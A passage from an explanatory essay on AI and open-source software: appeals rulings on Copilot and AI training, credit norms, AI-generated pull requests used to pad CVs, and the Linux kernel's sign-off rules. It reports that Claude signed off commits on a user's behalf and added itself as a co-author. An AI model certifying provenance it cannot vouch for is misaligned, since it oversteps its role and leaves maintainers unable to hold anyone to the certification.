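On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal. Miller wrote for the court that Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices, so it doesn't remove anything from an existing copy. Someone who deletes Ines's copyright line from her file and passes the file on may violate section 1202, but under the court's reasoning, a model that generates similar code without the line does not.

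The programmers also argued that the companies removed the notices before training, but the court refused to consider this because the programmers hadn't properly raised it earlier. CCIA, an industry group that supported GitHub in the case, subtitled its *Doe v. Github* (2026) "The Ninth Circuit saves AI Training". That overstates the result, since the court remarked that the complaint was not about training. CCIA acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to liability, and that a close resemblance can be evidence that somebody removed a notice.

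EFF also welcomed the ruling (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). It was concerned that the programmers' reading would turn a narrow rule into a general right of attribution. CCIA feared that such a right would also affect individuals who make something similar to an existing work. With such a right, a developer who read Ines's date function and then wrote a similar one by hand might face a claim for leaving out her name.

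The contract claims are still before the district court. Duane O'Brien, who runs the Open Source Initiative, said in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) that the appeals court did not decide whether the companies had honoured the programmers' licences. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends open-source licences, warned that the decision was easy to "overread" and noted that it leaves open whether generating code can infringe copyright.

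Two weeks later, another appeals court did rule on AI training, but in a case that did not involve code. Writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that Ross, a start-up, had not made fair use of the legal summaries in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

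Ross had used the summaries to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. The law firm Sterne Kessler described Ross's tool as "non-generative". A coding model competes less obviously with a calendar library, although a developer who can generate a date function may no longer need the library. A federal judge in California found that Meta's training on books was fair use. Thirteen authors have asked the judge for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

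The post may therefore be right that training broke no licences, but no US appeals court has decided the question for open-source code.

### The unwritten part of the bargain

A social contract needs an understanding that people relied on, and for copyleft code, the license states part of it. In *AI's Unpaid Debt*, Quips argues that contributors shared their work on condition that others would share their versions on the same terms, and that AI models pass the work on without that condition.

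Quips goes further and calls LLMs "copyright removal devices", because the US Copyright Office has advised that AI-generated works can't be copyrighted. This doesn't follow. If a model reproduces Ines's function, her copyright still covers whatever the model copied, even though the output may not get a new copyright. Quips has a better point about provenance, since people can't follow a licence they don't know about.

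Ines's MIT licence asked only that people keep her notice, so any wider expectation of credit was unwritten. The January post gives Tailwind-like styles and React patterns as examples of what models produce without naming the source. (React is a popular library for building web pages.)

Those are weak examples, because programmers have never expected credit for every use of a common pattern. A page written with Tailwind's styles also normally needs Tailwind itself, which comes with its name and licence.

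The complaint is more convincing for a small library like Ines's. Installing it adds its name to the program's list of dependencies, where colleagues and possible sponsors can see it, and raises its download count, which Ines can show to an employer. Generating a replacement does neither, even if the model learned the method from her code.

One objection is that programmers were copying code without credit long before LLMs. The Hacker News user nz recalled a C++ project that had more or less copied a distinctive structure for keeping data in order from another project with a different licence. nz considered this both a licence violation and plagiarism, but other programmers shrugged when nz raised it.

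This single forum anecdote doesn't show how common such copying was, but it suggests that the norm of giving credit was poorly enforced, and blaming AI for all uncredited use would be wrong. nz's claim that LLMs make such copying undetectable is too strong, since the programmers in the Copilot case found near-verbatim copies of their own code. A more important difference is that whoever copied the data structure knew where it came from and could have credited its author, while even an honest developer using a model often can't.

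### Pull requests as a way to build a profile

Credit may also help explain why maintainers' queues are growing. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil Alexander (2026) calls successful contributions "a kind of currency". GitHub displays contributors' pictures on a project's page, announces their contributions to their followers, and charts their daily activity on their profiles. Recruiters and hiring managers often look at these signs of experience.

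Alexander, who maintains an open-source project, describes how little effort it now takes to produce a pull request. Someone can ask Claude for a list of interesting projects, then ask it to find problems in them and open pull requests with the fixes, without using the software or caring about it. GitHub's activity chart counts a pull request when someone opens it, so even a rejected one can make a profile look busier. That may be why people keep sending patches that have little chance of being merged.

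An account that had been almost inactive since late 2018 sent Alexander's project three pull requests within a short time, correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. The corrections were right and harmless. But the project had plenty of more useful work marked in its code, and Alexander concluded that the pull requests "weren't about our project at all". He closed all three without replying because he didn't want a place on the contributor list to become a reward for asking an AI to fix typos.

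Alexander admits that this may have been unreasonable. Many projects advise beginners to start with small corrections, and someone returning to programming after several years might well do so. Closing the pull requests without giving a reason also gave the sender no chance to learn what the project needed. But merging them would have rewarded the sender as much as someone who had spent an evening on a real bug.

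He suspects the same motive behind some security reports. People who report a vulnerability traditionally get credit in its public notice (CVE). He writes that the reports his project has received recently were all obviously AI-generated, and he wonders whether the senders care about the fixes or want an easy credit. The project has sometimes declined to issue notices for minor problems, partly because coordinating a private fix and a release takes a lot of work.

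Afroz and colleagues found similar suspicions in the discussions they read. One Reddit user summed up the incentives as "push code fast, get PRs merged, pad the resume". Another warned of people building "realistic looking GitHub profiles" to attack the software supply chain by hiding malicious code in software that other programs depend on, but didn't identify anyone who had done this. Such an attacker needs maintainers' trust, as the person behind the xz utils attack did, and AI could make a convincing contribution history much easier to build.

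All of this is testimony from maintainers, who are guessing at motives from the submissions they receive. Neither Alexander nor the researchers asked the senders why they had submitted them. Afroz and colleagues identified 19 passages about incentives, compared with 77 about the volume of submissions. Only one of the 19 came from the mailing list for mentors, who deal with newcomers most directly. Some senders may want to help, and others may just be trying out an agent, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to be.

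If profile padding is common, employers can learn less about a contributor from a merged pull request. Employers who realise this will give merged pull requests less weight, which would reduce the incentive to pad profiles but would also hurt contributors who did the work themselves.

### Who signs for the code

The account that sent Alexander's typo fixes seems to have left even the formalities to Claude, which signed off the commits on the user's behalf and added itself as a co-author. The Linux kernel project has rules against a model signing off commits for a user.

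A sign-off is a line at the end of a commit message that starts with "Signed-off-by" and gives a person's name and email address. By adding it, the person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the change and have the right to submit it under the project's licence, that they based it on work whose licence allows this, or that they received it from someone who certified the same. Maintainers who pass a patch on add their own sign-offs, so the finished commit shows who handled it.

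The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that the submitter has the right to contribute the code. A model can't own code or license it to anyone, and nobody can hold it responsible for a false statement. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, check that it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it. AI assistants may find and fix bugs, but they must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything themselves.

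The sign-off identifies who is responsible for code more reliably than it proves where the code came from. Suppose a developer submits a generated function that reproduces code under a licence the kernel can't accept. The developer may have signed in good faith, with no practical way to check everything the model learned from. If the original author complains, the maintainers know whom to ask, but the developer may not be able to tell them anything useful.

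Kernel developers record AI's part separately, in a line that begins "Assisted-by". The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the policy, promised to write down what the maintainers agreed but did not commit to enforcing it. The document came out with Linux 7.0.

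At first, the line had to name the AI tool and the exact version of the model, along with any specialised analysis tools. Contributors didn't have to list ordinary tools such as text editors. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the name and version with "LLM". He wrote that naming them gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little or no useful information. By September, Linux kernel documentation used the shorter form.

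Brauner's change kept the record of AI use but removed the credit to the company that made the model. As a result, developers can no longer search the tags for one model's work. If they discovered that a particular version often made the same mistake or reproduced somebody else's code, they would have to look through every patch marked "LLM". This matters less than it otherwise would because contributors had not reliably recorded the version before the change.

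### When disclosure can cost a contributor the merge

The kernel's tag depends on contributors being honest about their use of AI, but many projects give them a reason to hide it. Godot turned down de Icaza's tested fix after he disclosed how he had used AI, though the maintainers might never have known if he had said nothing.

Suppose a careful AI-assisted patch has a 60% chance of being merged if the sender hides the AI use and a 40% chance if they disclose it. Even if maintainers reject every patch whose sender they catch hiding AI use, hiding it gives the patch a better chance unless they catch more than a third of those senders. These numbers are invented, but maintainers would find it hard to catch a third of the people who hide AI use in good patches, which look much like handwritten ones. Careless senders are easier to catch, but maintainers could usually reject their patches as faulty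 anyway.

The available evidence fits this. In the slop study by Raskin and colleagues, only about one in seven senders disclosed AI use at the outset, and people reporting vulnerabilities to curl soon stopped admitting to it. Neither example shows how often people who contribute good patches disclose AI use.

Most of the people Afroz and colleagues surveyed would still adopt a disclosure rule. One reason is that it lets maintainers treat hidden AI use as a violation in itself. A maintainer who finds a model's signature in a patch with no disclosure can then close it without arguing about the code. But the rule penalizes only people who get caught, and a reviewer can still infer very little from a missing disclosure about how the author wrote the patch.

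Kernel contributors have less to lose by disclosing AI use because the project allows AI-assisted patches. Regular contributors also have a reputation to protect, since maintainers who catch them lying could distrust their later work. The "Assisted-by: LLM" tag is therefore probably most reliable for people the maintainers already know. But as more of them use AI for routine work, the tag will be less useful for identifying patches that need a closer look.

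The sign-off doesn't have that problem, because a person has to answer for the patch whether or not they used AI. But it only works if that person is still around when something goes wrong. Someone who plans to send more patches next year has good reason to read the code before signing, while a stranger who just wants another entry on a CV can let a model sign and then abandon the account.
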